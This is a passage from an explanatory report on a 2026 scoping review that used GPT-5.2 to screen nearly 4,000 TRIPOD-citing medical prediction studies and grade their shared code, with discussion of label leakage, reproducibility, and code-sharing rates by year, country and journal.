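# The 2026 AI audit of code sharing in nearly 4,000 medical prediction studies

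## What the study examined and why research code matters

*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) investigated how often medical researchers publish the computer code behind their prediction models, and in what condition. The team was led from Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text), to examine 3,967 studies and grade 380 linked code repositories, which are online collections of programs and related files. About one study in eight shared its code, and much of that code lacked information other researchers would need to reuse it.

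The audit, a review of current practice, is the first stage of a project to develop TRIPOD-Code, a checklist on how to share the code of prediction studies. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) set out the plan on 10 February in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*. The preprint of the review followed in April. On 13 October Dana-Farber reported the review's publication in *Nature Medicine*, in a summary that the cancer news site OncLive carried as *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research* (2026). MIT News published an article by Deborah (2026), *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code*, on 19 November. All detailed figures on the audit in this report come from the April preprint and may differ slightly from those in the journal.

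Only part of the team works at MIT. Thomas Sounack, the first author, is at Dana-Farber, and the two senior authors are Charlotta Lindvall of Dana-Farber and Tom Pollard of MIT. Sounack wrote the software with Raffaele Giancotti of the University of Calabria in Italy. The eleven authors work in six countries: the United States, Italy, Belgium, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat named only MIT in its headline and mentioned Dana-Farber in the text below. Two of the authors, Gary Collins and Karel Moons, are also the lead authors on the TRIPOD guidelines, on which the audit builds, so the audit partly measured how researchers had responded to the pair's own earlier advice.

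### Prediction models and the TRIPOD checklists

A prediction model is a formula or algorithm that combines two or more facts about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now (diagnosis) or will have some outcome later (prognosis). Well-known examples are the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists both, along with models for heart surgery, breast cancer and brain injury. Doctors use these estimates to decide, for example, whom to refer for further tests. Researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, and in the first twelve months of the covid-19 pandemic they produced at least 731 studies of models for the disease.

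Older models usually came from regression, a family of statistical methods that produce an equation which can be printed in a paper and applied with a calculator. Many machine learning models cannot be written out so compactly. Collins and colleagues note that for some of them, even the predictors (the facts that go into the model) remain unclear.

TRIPOD, short for Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis, is a checklist of what to report in studies of medical prediction models. The first version, which had 37 items, appeared in 2015 in response to concern that papers left out too much for readers to judge or use the models. TRIPOD+AI replaced it in April 2024, with 27 main items divided into 52 sub-items, and applies equally to regression and machine learning. Both versions cover only reporting, so a paper can comply in full even if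 the model it describes is badly built.

The 2015 checklist had no explicit item on code, although the longer explanatory paper that accompanied it did discuss the subject, as Sounack and colleagues point out. TRIPOD+AI includes one in its open science section, item 18f, under which authors give details of the availability of their analytical code. A footnote defines this as the code used for the analysis, including data cleaning, feature engineering (turning raw records into the inputs a model uses), model building and evaluation. An author can satisfy the literal wording by stating that the code is unavailable, and the item does not describe a usable repository. Pollard and colleagues intend TRIPOD-Code to fill that gap.

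### Code, data and the finished model

TRIPOD+AI covers the sharing of study data in item 18e and of analytical code in item 18f. Both items apply to every study, whether it develops a model or only tests one. Item 22 covers sharing the finished model and applies to studies that develop one. Authors meet it by giving the full formula, a file containing the model or some other means of calculating a new patient's risk.

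A team can share any one of these and withhold the rest. If it publishes only its finished model, as an online calculator, doctors elsewhere can enter their own patients' details and compare the predicted risks with what happens to them. But they cannot find out which patients the developers left out or how the developers handled missing test results. Complete analytical code records those decisions, and a reader can study it without seeing any patient records. To reproduce the published numbers, however, the reader also needs the data, which privacy rules or licences may keep inside the hospital. For such cases, Pollard and colleagues recommend demo or synthetic data, meaning sample or artificial records that let others run the programs and see what they do.

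The audit was about analytical code. The program that applies a trained model to a new patient is a borderline case. Pollard and colleagues call it implementation code and place it with the model, under item 22. Complex AI models strengthen the case for keeping the model separate from the analytical code, because developers sometimes have to manage the trained weights (the numbers a model has learned from its data) separately from the programs that produced them.

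### Why a methods section is not enough

A research team makes many choices when it prepares data, develops a model and evaluates its performance. Pollard calls these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". Several options may be defensible at each step, and they can lead to different results. A paper may not describe every choice because, as Pollard says in the article by Deborah, "a methods section in a paper can only capture so much detail".

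Missing values are a convenient example. A hypothetical model estimates the risk of dying within 30 days of admission from two predictors, age and blood lactate, which tends to rise in severe illness. The hospital's records include 240 patients over 70, but doctors ordered the lactate test for only half of them, mostly those who looked unwell.

| Lactate result | Patients | Deaths within 30 days |
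|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 12 |
| Normal | 80 | 8 |
| Not measured | 120 | 2 |

One analyst drops every patient without a lactate result, which leaves 120. Of the 80 with normal lactate, 8 died, so the model gives a patient over 70 with a normal result a risk of 10%. A second analyst reasons that doctors skip the test when they see no cause for alarm, and fills in each missing result as normal. The normal group now has 200 patients and 10 deaths, so the risk for the same patient is 5%. Both analysts get 30% for high lactate. If the hospital more closely monitors everyone with a risk above 8%, the patient with a normal result gets the extra monitoring only under the first model.

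Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. The first figure describes patients whom doctors thought worth testing. The second also includes healthier patients whom nobody tested, and whose death rate was under 2%, a number that does not appear in either model's results. The better way to handle untested patients depends on how the hospital will use the model, particularly whether it will test everyone. Item 11 of TRIPOD+AI covers missing data, but an author could meet it by stating that the team filled in missing lactate values, without saying what a single line of the code would show: whether the team used a normal value or, say, the average of the measured ones.

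Pollard had used the same phrase nine years earlier in *Reproducibility in critical care* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2017), which measured how far the text of real papers falls short. It covered 28 published studies that predicted deaths among intensive care patients. All of them used MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, so access to the data was no obstacle. The three researchers tried to rebuild the patient groups for 38 experiments from the descriptions in the papers. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the reported one. In the worst case, the paper reported 10,202 patients and the reconstruction produced 21,969.

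Papers left out ordinary details, such as how long a patient had to stay in intensive care to count, or whether a second admission counted separately. Some restricted the study to "medical" intensive care patients, which could mean those in the medical unit or those under the care of the medical service, and in this hospital the two groups differ. One of the closest matches, 10,066 patients against 10,696, came from a study whose author had described the group at length in a doctoral thesis. Only 3 of the 28 papers had openly available code.

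Some of the mismatch has other causes. Johnson and colleagues rebuilt every group in the third version of MIMIC, though some of the original teams had used the second, and they chose not to contact the original authors, who might have clarified a good deal. But they had already excluded studies whose selection rules they could not follow, so the remaining 28 were easier to rebuild. They also fitted a plain logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to each rebuilt group, and in 64% of comparisons it equalled or beat the best performance in the original paper. The comparison is rough because the groups matched imperfectly, but it suggests that the selection and preparation of the data can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, which papers usually describe at greater length. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* that inconsistent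 and poorly documented data preparation still leads to different performance figures for the same task on the same dataset.

### Hospital death models with information from after discharge

A choice hidden in the data preparation can also make a model look far better than it is. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of diagnostic codes to predict what will happen to a patient during a hospital stay. Hospitals use these codes, from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), for billing. Staff can add and revise them during the stay and finalize them only after discharge. In the paper's example, a patient arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and days later has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, when a prediction would be useful, the record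 contains only the abdominal pain, but the final list of codes also contains the cardiac arrest. If a model receives the final list, information about the outcome (the "label") has leaked into its inputs, a fault that researchers call label leakage.

The team used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients from MIMIC-IV, the newest version of the database, to test how much diagnostic codes alone reveal about deaths in hospital. They trained three common kinds of model to predict these deaths using only the codes from the same stay, deliberately leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and medications. They split the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for the final test, and removed from the tuning and test groups any patient who also appeared in the training group.

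They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The three models scored between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models that had used the same data with many more kinds of input. The most heavily weighted codes explain these high scores. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220 and a code for brain death by about 113. Such a model would be useless at the bedside because brain death can be entered as an input only after the patient has died.

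Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC, starting with the most cited per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event within the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnostic codes from that admission as inputs, even though the database's documentation explains that staff assign these codes after the stay. The percentage covers only well-cited work on one database. It also does not show how much the codes improved each of the 37 models, because the models generally had other inputs and some codes stand for chronic illnesses, such as diabetes, that doctors would have known about on the first day. The team suspects that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders cannot inspect, but acknowledges that it has no findings to support this.

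A reader with the code of such a study could check this directly. The lines that fetch the inputs from the database show whether the diagnoses come from the current admission or from earlier ones. MIMIC has no time stamps for its diagnostic codes, so any use of codes from the current admission is a warning sign. For other inputs, the reader could look for a cut-off time after which the program ignores new entries. Because other researchers can get access to MIMIC, the reader could also remove the diagnostic codes, run the program again and see how far the AUROC falls.

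Sometimes the text of a paper is enough, as when Ramadan and colleagues identified their 37 studies by reading the articles. It is harder to judge papers that list an illness among the inputs without giving its source, because the developers may have taken it from an earlier visit, which would be legitimate, or from the final bill. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, which compares models for recognizing sepsis in MIMIC-IV, includes a check of its source code. The check confirmed that the neural networks were tested on one fixed set, a fifth of the data, whereas a stricter design would have rotated several test sets. It also showed that some data preparation took place before the data were split into training and test sets, which can pass information from one to the other, and it found no verified time limit on the inputs. Nobody could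 independently confirm how the five remaining models were tested.

### Three meanings of reproducibility

Researchers may mean different things when they call a result reproducible. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, distinguish technical, statistical and conceptual reproducibility (which they call "replicability"). A result is technically reproducible if another person can obtain exactly the reported numbers from the same code and data. It is statistically reproducible if it holds up under changes that should make no difference, such as a new random division of the patients into training and test sets. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) adds the example of a new sample of patients from the same population. Conceptual reproducibility, the broadest of the three, requires the finding to hold in other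 hospitals as well, among patients with the same illness but a different social background.

Analytical code matters most directly for technical reproducibility. Wu and colleagues regard this as the precondition for investigating the other kinds, which is a slight overstatement, because a hospital that has the finished model can test it on its own patients without seeing the development code. If the model performs badly, though, the hospital will need the code to find out why. A technically reproducible result can also be wrong. If a model has data leakage, anyone who reruns it on the same data with the same settings will get the same inflated AUROC.

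McDermott and colleagues warn that published code may also fail the technical test because it may not run properly or may lack critical details. In the audit, GPT-5.2 read the files in each repository and recorded features that make reuse easier or harder. The team did not run the programs to see whether they reproduced the published results, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than Dana-Farber made in its October summary on OncLive, which described the shared code as "rarely reproducible".

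## How the studies were chosen and searched for code

The audit is a scoping review, a type of literature review that maps what researchers in a field have done. In *Systematic review or scoping review?*, Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018) recommend a systematic review for finding out whether a treatment works, since it appraises the evidence and combines it into an answer. A scoping review suits broader questions, including how researchers carry out their work. One of their examples is a review of studies of wear in artificial hips, which called for more standardization because the studies measured wear in so many ways. The code audit has a similar purpose, since TRIPOD-Code is meant to standardize the practices the audit describes.

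Scoping reviews generally do not judge the quality of the studies they include, and this one counts a paper the same whether its model is useless or excellent. Scoping reviews are supposed to follow a protocol written in advance. Sounack and colleagues registered theirs in February 2026, six months after the cut-off date of their literature search, so the registration alone does not prove that they set the rules before seeing any papers.

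### Why the team started from citations

The team looked for papers that cite TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI. A search by topic would have been much harder. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing prediction models by 2024. Their search terms returned 5.7 million records for 1995 to 2020, but only 222 of a random 10,660 they screened (about one in 48) developed a model. By contrast, of the papers citing TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI whose text the audit team could retrieve, three-quarters were relevant.

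For TRIPOD-Code, Pollard and colleagues also wanted to know how well authors who use the existing checklists report their code, and which problems those checklists do not address. Citing TRIPOD shows that an author knew of the checklist, but it is only weak evidence of use, because an author can cite it and ignore most of its items.

This approach leaves out many studies. The audit includes 820 papers from 2024, whereas Arshi and colleagues estimate that new regression models alone have recently accounted for about 10,000 articles a year.

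### From 7,173 citations to 3,967 papers

Several journals published the TRIPOD statements simultaneously, so PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, has 12 entries for the 2015 version and 2 for TRIPOD+AI. The team downloaded PubMed's list of articles citing each entry as of 11 August 2025 and merged the lists.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to TRIPOD (6,762) and TRIPOD+AI (411) | – | 7,173 |
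| Remove duplicate entries | 515 | 6,658 |
| Remove papers without retrievable full text | 1,407 | 5,251 |
| Remove papers outside the scope | 1,284 | 3,967 |

Most of the duplicates are probably papers that cite more than one journal's version of the 2015 statement, since only 17 papers in the final sample cite both TRIPOD and TRIPOD+AI.

The largest cut removed 1,407 papers that the team's software could not fetch through the open-access service of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. The team set this requirement so that anyone could repeat the review without a subscription. Some papers that are free to read in the archive are not in the open-access collection. According to PubMed Central's *PMC Open Access Subset*, the collection holds articles under Creative Commons or similar licences, which allow reuse, and other articles in the archive are not available for text mining.

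PubMed's citation lists also have gaps, because PubMed doesn't hold every paper's reference list. For years it got reference lists only from papers in PubMed Central. The National Library of Medicine, which runs both services, began accepting them from publishers as well in 2019 (National Library of Medicine, 2019). An Ohio State University library guide recommends the commercial databases Scopus and Web of Science for a more complete list of citations. Any paper whose references PubMed never received is missing even from the 7,173, and such papers are more likely to come from outside PubMed Central.

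The remaining 1,284 papers cited a TRIPOD statement but did not develop, update or validate a prediction model. One example is a protocol for building a model in a future study.

### What GPT-5.2 received and returned

GPT-5.2 screened each paper for scope and looked for code in one pass. The team gave it a paragraph of instructions and the full text of each paper, without figures, tables or appendices. The instructions allowed any kind of model, including those that work on images or free text, as long as the work on the model took place in the study itself.

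GPT-5.2 was instructed to include a study that uses "any statistical model", with Cox regression (a method for analysing the time until an event) and multivariable logistic regression as examples. This wording is looser than the rest of the instructions. Taken literally, it would admit a paper that uses logistic regression to test whether smoking causes complications after surgery, even if the paper was never meant to predict anything for an individual patient. The human annotators' guidelines were stricter and required a model that makes estimates for individuals. The loose wording seems to have done little harm, because GPT-5.2's decisions on scope closely matched those of two human readers in a check of 500 papers.

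The team also specified the form of the answer with a structured output schema. This is a template, written in code, that lists the fields a reply must have and the type of entry that each can hold. Without one, an LLM might answer with a paragraph for one paper and a list for the next, and somebody would have to read thousands of replies before counting anything. With the schema, every paper yields a record in the same format, which an ordinary program can sort and count. The audit's schema had six fields:

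- whether the paper is in scope, as true or false
- a brief reason for that decision
- the country of the first author's institution, in a standard spelling, so that "UK" and "Great Britain" do not end up as two countries
- a link to the code repository
- the parts of the paper in which a code availability statement appears, chosen from nine options such as "methods", "data availability section" and "other"
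- the sentence that introduces the link

The last three can stay empty. A schema checks only the format of an answer, so a wrong country spelled correctly would pass.

Fixed search terms would have worked poorly because authors "discuss and link to code from a paper in many different ways", as Sounack says in the article by Deborah. A search for "GitHub" would find many of the right links, but it would also find links to software that the authors had merely used, and it would miss code in a supplement.

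### Rules for hard cases

GPT-5.2 was to report a repository only if the paper presented it as containing the code used to conduct the study. Other people's libraries and tools did not count, even if the whole analysis depended on them. Repositories for trained models or datasets did not count either.

Some real papers were borderline cases. A study of types of hypertension linked to a GitHub repository with saved copies of its trained models. GPT-5.2 returned the link, but the human readers had not counted it because it was not strictly analysis code. Sounack and colleagues call the case inherently ambiguous. Another paper linked to an interactive web application. The human readers recorded it as code, but GPT-5.2 returned nothing, which was correct under the rules.

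Code in a supplement counted only if the paper explicitly said it was there, in which case GPT-5.2 entered "Appendix" in place of a link. GPT-5.2 did not receive the appendices, so it could not check their contents. A paper that only referred readers to "Supplementary File 2" for further details would not be counted as sharing code, even if the file contained code.

The rules were looser for imprecise links. GPT-5.2 could report a link to an author's profile page on a site such as GitHub, even if the link didn't name a repository. Such links typically failed later, when the team's software tried to download the files. If a link led to a subfolder or a particular release, GPT-5.2 had to return the address of the whole repository.

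The schema has no entry for code that authors offer to send on request. If a paper has no link or supplement to record, all three code fields stay empty, just as they do for a paper that never mentions code. The schema also allows only one link per paper, so if a team kept its data-cleaning code in one repository and its model-building code in another, the record would show only one of them.

### An invented paper and its record

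Suppose a team at a hospital in Portugal publishes a model that estimates the risk of delirium after hip surgery from six facts about the patient. The paper cites TRIPOD+AI and is in the open-access collection. Its methods section says that the team fitted a logistic regression with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and links to the library's GitHub page. It also mentions that the team's own code is public. The "Data availability" section says that patient records cannot leave the hospital, then adds "The code for data preparation and modelling is available at:" and links to the "scripts" folder in a GitHub repository named "hip-delirium". The model's coefficients are in a supplementary table.

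| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| In scope | True |
| Reason | The study develops a logistic regression model to predict delirium after hip surgery from six predictors. |
| Country | Portugal |
| Repository link | Address of "hip-delirium", without the folder "scripts" |
| Places of the statement | Methods; data availability section |
| Wording | "The code for data preparation and modelling is available at:" |

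The record leaves out the link to scikit-learn, because other people wrote the library, and the supplementary table, because coefficients are part of the finished model. If the authors had linked only to scikit-learn, the last three fields would be empty and the paper would count as not sharing code. If they had written that their Python code was in Supplementary File 2, the link field would contain "Appendix".

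The record shows that the authors say they share their code, but at this point nobody has opened the "hip-delirium" repository, and it could still be private or empty.

### Whether the sample overstates code sharing

By the team's count, 12.2% of the 3,967 papers shared code. Authors who cite a reporting checklist have probably thought more about transparency than other authors, so the percentage could be lower among prediction studies in general.

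Sounack and colleagues describe this problem in two ways that seem to conflict. In the preprint's methods section, they say that the sample gives a "conservative estimate" of code sharing among studies attentive to reporting standards, which would normally mean an estimate more likely to be too low than too high. Under limitations, they say that it may overestimate sharing in the broader literature.

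Both statements make sense if "conservative" refers to the conclusion that code sharing is uncommon. If only one in eight papers shares code in a group that pays unusual attention to reporting, and other authors share less, then code sharing is even rarer in the literature as a whole. The team uses the word this way in an appendix, where it explains that GPT-5.2's errors would tend to overstate good practice, "making our conclusions conservative". The same bias would weaken a claim that at least 12% of all prediction studies share their code.

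It is harder to establish whether authors who do not cite TRIPOD share less. *Open science practices need substantial improvement in prognostic model studies in oncology* (Collins, Whittle and colleagues, 2024) examined 46 studies that used machine learning to develop prognostic models for cancer. The studies were found through a database search, and only 4 reported using TRIPOD. Twelve had a statement about code, but two offered it only on request, so at most ten (22%) had public code. That is well above 12.2%, the opposite of what we would expect if authors who cite TRIPOD shared more. However, the sample is so small that each paper changes the result by about two percentage points, and researchers who use machine learning may be more used to publishing code than those who use older statistical methods.

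A broader sample suggests the opposite. Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2022) drew a random sample of cancer papers from 2019 for *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*. Of the 274 that used inferential statistics, 10 (4%) reported that code was publicly available. But these papers included laboratory experiments and studies of treatments, and many of the papers in the audit are more recent. Neither comparison separates the effect of citing TRIPOD from differences in method, subject and year. Doing so would require applying the same screening to a random sample of prediction studies that do not cite TRIPOD.

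Including only open-access papers could also raise the figure. *Code sharing in ecology and evolution increases citation rates but remains uncommon* examined 1,001 papers published between 2010 and 2022, and found code for 8.5% of the open-access papers and 4.2% of the others. In the cancer sample, the odds of sharing data, rather than code, were 2.2 times as high in fully open-access journals as in papers behind a paywall. The effect halved when Hamilton and colleagues accounted for the journals' data-sharing policies, so part of the difference may come from stricter rules at open-access journals.

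A rough calculation suggests that this bias is small among the papers on the team's list. If three-quarters of the 1,407 unretrievable papers were in scope, as in the rest of the list, the audit missed about 1,060 relevant studies. The overall code-sharing rate would fall from 12.2% to about 10.9% if those studies shared code half as often as the included ones, and to 9.6% if none did. The calculation doesn't cover papers missing from PubMed's citation lists, or the much larger number of prediction studies that never cite TRIPOD.

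## How many studies shared code

The share of studies with code depends on what counts as sharing. GPT-5.2 recorded code for 522 of the 3,967 papers (13.2%). The published headline figure is based on 482 of them (12.2%), and the team's software could open the code of only 380 (9.6%).

### Three counts from the same papers

Of the 522 papers, 447 linked to a repository and 75 stated that their code was in a supplement. Sounack and colleagues built a program to download every linked repository and check it for source code. It worked with GitHub, which hosted 83.4% of the repositories, and with GitLab, Gitee, Zenodo, Figshare and the Open Science Framework. For 38 links it found nothing to download, typically because the repository was private, the address contained a mistake, or the link led to an author's profile page. Two other repositories contained no source code. Excluding these 40 papers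 leaves 482.

| What counts as sharing code | Papers | Share of 3,967 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper links to code or states that it is in a supplement | 522 | 13.2% (computed here) |
| The same, without failed links and repositories that lack code | 482 | 12.2% |
| The team's program downloaded the code | 380 | 9.6% (computed here) |

The program found at least one non-empty source code file for 380 of the 482 papers. Sounack and colleagues took the authors' word for the other 102, of which 75 had code in a supplement and 27 linked to hosts that the program did not support. Including them to avoid underestimating sharing was reasonable, but the team described the 482 papers less precisely than they counted them. The abstract describes them as the papers with code sharing statements, although 522 papers had one. The discussion describes them as studies "reporting accessible code", although the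 team could not confirm access for about a fifth of them.

The unchecked papers probably have little effect on the rate. Of the 420 links to supported hosts, 40 (9.5%) led to no code. If code was missing as often from the supplements and unsupported hosts, about ten more papers would be removed from the count and the rate would fall to 11.9%. The rate could also be too low, because a person who lands on an author's profile page can often identify the right repository by its name, which the program did not try to do.

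All three counts are based on what was online when the team ran its analysis, at least four months after it compiled the list of papers in August 2025. A paper therefore counts as sharing code if its authors uploaded the code late, but not if they had closed the repository by then.

None of the counts include authors who offer code on request. Earlier research supports leaving them out. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of sharing in medicine, including some that asked researchers for their code. The success rate in those studies ranged from 0% to 23%. Even among researchers who had promised code on request, no study obtained it from more than 43%, according to the review's preprint, *Rates and predictors of data and code sharing*.

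### Growth since 2015

One of the 16 papers from 2015 shared code, as did two of the 44 from 2016. The figures were 119 of 820 (14.5%) for 2024 and 74 of 468 (15.8%) for 2025, up to the search date of 11 August.

The earliest years have too few papers to serve as a baseline. One paper in 16 sharing code is a rate of 6.3%, but the 95% interval (the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well) runs from about 1% to 28%. All 2,679 papers from before 2024 make a firmer baseline, and 289 of them, or 10.8% (computed here), shared code. The 2025 rate is five percentage points higher, a difference that chance would not easily produce. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is only 1.3 points and could well be due to chance.

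Dead links could create a false trend, since older repositories have had more time to disappear, but the effect cannot be large here. Even if all 40 papers the team removed dated from before 2024, putting them back would raise the earlier rate only to 12.3%.

By 2025 the increase was mostly among papers that cite TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 checklist. That year, 30 of the 101 papers that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code (29.7%), compared with 42 of the 356 that cited only the original TRIPOD (11.8%). Another 11 papers cited both. The gap of 18 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 27 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Papers citing only TRIPOD shared code about as often in 2025 as they had on average since 2015 (11.4%). The published totals imply that their rate reached about 13% in 2024 and then fell.

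Sounack and colleagues describe the rate for TRIPOD+AI as nearly three times as high, though two and a half times is closer. The difference does not prove that the new checklist changed anyone's behaviour. Researchers who took up TRIPOD+AI within its first year or so may be the ones who would have published their code anyway. If they had previously cited the 2015 version, their switch would have raised the rate in the new group and lowered it in the old one, even if none of them changed whether they shared code. The combined rate does not depend on which checklist researchers cite, and it has risen much less.

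### Differences between countries and journals

The first author was at an institution in China for 32.4% of the papers, in the United States for 11.6% and in the United Kingdom for 9.1%. Among countries with more than ten papers, Finland (33.3%), Belgium (26.7%) and Israel (23.1%) had the highest rates of code sharing.

The country rankings deserve little weight. A rate of 33.3% could come from as few as 12 papers, four of them with code, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 61%. With so many small samples, the top country's position is also probably due partly to chance. A country's rate also depends partly on where its researchers publish, because code-sharing rates differ far more between journals than between countries.

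Of the 71 journals in the audit with more than ten papers each, four had code for more than half of their papers. The table's counts of papers with code and its intervals were calculated for this report from the published percentages. The intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

| Journal | Papers with code | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Communications* | 10 of 14 | 71.4% | 45% to 88% |
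| *npj Digital Medicine* | 16 of 28 | 57.1% | 39% to 73% |
| *PLOS Digital Health* | 10 of 19 | 52.6% | 32% to 73% |
| *PLOS Medicine* | 10 of 19 | 52.6% | 32% to 73% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the four journals is not meaningful. If two of the ten *Nature Communications* papers that shared code had not done so, the journal would have fallen to 57.1%, level with *npj Digital Medicine*. But even the low ends of the intervals are well above 12.2%, so we can safely conclude that papers in these journals, all of which give authors guidance on sharing code, share it unusually often. Three of the audit's authors disclose current or recent posts at journals in the table. Leo Anthony Celi is editor in chief of *PLOS Digital Health*, Tom Pollard serves or recently served on its editorial board, and Hyeonhoon Lee is an associate editor of *npj Digital Medicine*. These posts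 are unlikely to have affected the ranking, because it is a simple count.

Such journals publish only a small part of the field. The four published 80 of the audited papers, about 2% of the total, including 46 of the 482 that shared code. Without those 80 papers, the overall rate of code sharing would be 11.2%.

Of the 71 journals, 17 had no paper with code. A journal with 11 papers has about a 24% chance of scoring zero even if its authors share code at the average rate, so if all 71 journals had exactly 11 papers, we would expect 17 zeros from luck alone. With 20 papers, the chance falls to about 7%. Some of the journals had considerably more than 11 papers, so luck probably explains only part of the 17. We can't tell which of these journals really lag behind without knowing how many papers each had.

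### Where authors mention their code

Authors most often announced their code in the data availability section (232 papers) or the methods (211), and less often in supplementary material (84). GPT-5.2 could also label the location as a separate code availability section, but this was not among the three most common. Readers looking for code may therefore need to check the data availability section.

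The statement appeared in one place in 68.6% of papers, in two places in 29.1% and in three in 2.1%. Sounack and colleagues present these figures as covering the 447 papers with a repository link, but no whole number out of 447 gives 68.6%, whereas 358 out of 522 does. The figures therefore seem to cover all 522 papers, and the 84 statements in supplementary material probably include those from many of the 75 papers whose code was in a supplement.

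Of the 522 sentences that GPT-5.2 extracted from the papers, 94.4% occurred only once. The most common sentence appeared eight times, another appeared three times, and nine more appeared twice. The wording varied less than the percentage suggests, because the comparison counted sentences as different even if they differed only in capital letters. "Code is available at" and "The code is available at" would also count as two separate sentences. *npj Digital Medicine* prints sample statements in its instructions to authors, but the team did not find them recurring in the papers.

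The differences in content matter more to a reader. Some sentences mentioned only "code", while others specified code for data preparation and analysis, or for developing and evaluating the model. If a paper mentions only "code", its repository may contain the code for every step or only the last, and the reader has to open it to find out.

### Counts across medicine

Public code was far rarer in medicine as a whole in the recent past. In their preprint, Hamilton and colleagues combined the results of 26 earlier studies and estimated that 0.3% of medical articles from 2016 to 2021 included a statement that their code was public (95% interval 0% to 1%). They estimated a rate of 0.1% (0% to 0.3%) from 21 studies that had checked whether the code was available. The first estimate draws on 707,943 articles and the second on only 3,843, because checking takes much longer than reading a statement.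 Neither rate rose meaningfully over time.

The audit's 12.2% is about forty times the first of these estimates, but the two describe different kinds of research. Hamilton and colleagues covered all kinds of medical articles, including many that involved little or no programming. Nearly every team in the audit must have run a computer analysis to build or test its model, though a few may have used menu-based statistics software and have no script to publish. The audit also covers several more recent years and is limited to papers that cite a reporting checklist.

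Counting only papers that involved code gives a much higher sharing rate than counting all papers. In 2024 the journal *Science* worked with the company DataSeer, whose software searches article text for signs of open research practices. Among papers that had generated code, 41% in *Science* shared it, compared with 29% at the publisher PLOS and 8% at Taylor and Francis. The audit's figure is more comparable to these percentages than to the 0.3%, and falls towards the lower end of their range.

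The choice of articles can make an even larger difference. In *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues (2024) examined 453 biomedical articles from 2016 to 2021, the same years as in Hamilton and colleagues' review. Of the 204 that reported primary analyses, 36.3% shared code (29.9% with data and 6.4% without), more than a hundred times the pooled estimate for medicine. They also report that sharing grew from 7.3% in 2016 to 49.9% in 2021, but these percentages are cumulative, with each year's articles added to those of earlier years. They can only go up, so they cannot show how the rate changed from year to year.

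Samples closer to the audit's subject give figures on both sides of 12.2%. At most 22% of the 46 machine learning studies of cancer prognosis discussed earlier, which were found in a December 2022 search, had public code. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies*, a 2025 review of machine learning in cancer care, compared papers with the TRIPOD+AI checklist and found that 93% gave no details of how to get the analytical code. At most 7% shared it, since a paper could also give details by explaining that the code was not available.

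### Healthcare AI

Wu and colleagues looked for shared code in 2,610 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024, 2,082 from PubMed and 528 from three specialist conferences. They searched the main text, excluding the reference list, for mentions of GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Google's Colab, a service for running programs online. Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers mentioned any of these, and the rate hardly changed over the period.

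Unlike the audit's rule, this one counts a paper that merely links to somebody else's software on GitHub, which GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore, and misses code in a supplement or on any other host. When Wu and colleagues read 30 papers themselves, they found that 23% shared code, the same rate that the search had given. The agreement is partly luck, because their accuracy figures imply that the search found only five of the seven papers with code and wrongly included two others. With only 30 papers, the 95% interval around 23% runs from about 12% to 41%, so the result is compatible with the audit's.

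The best-known number from the study is that 74% of papers "rely on private datasets or do not share their code". A paper that shared all its code but used confidential hospital records would count towards the 74%, so the figure is not the share of papers without code.

The conference papers in the same study shared code significantly more often, and their rate rose over time. Even at Machine Learning for Healthcare, the conference with less sharing, up to 42% of recent papers had code. Both the conference and journal papers are about AI in healthcare, so the subject alone cannot explain the journals' much lower rate. Greater use of public data at the conferences may be part of the reason. Between 60% and 70% of the conference papers used public datasets, against about 25% of the PubMed papers, and researchers who are open about their data tend to be open about their code too. In the medical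 literature, Hamilton and colleagues estimated that researchers who had verifiably shared their data were 42 times as likely to share code as those who had not, although the interval is very wide, from 12 to 146.

### AI conferences

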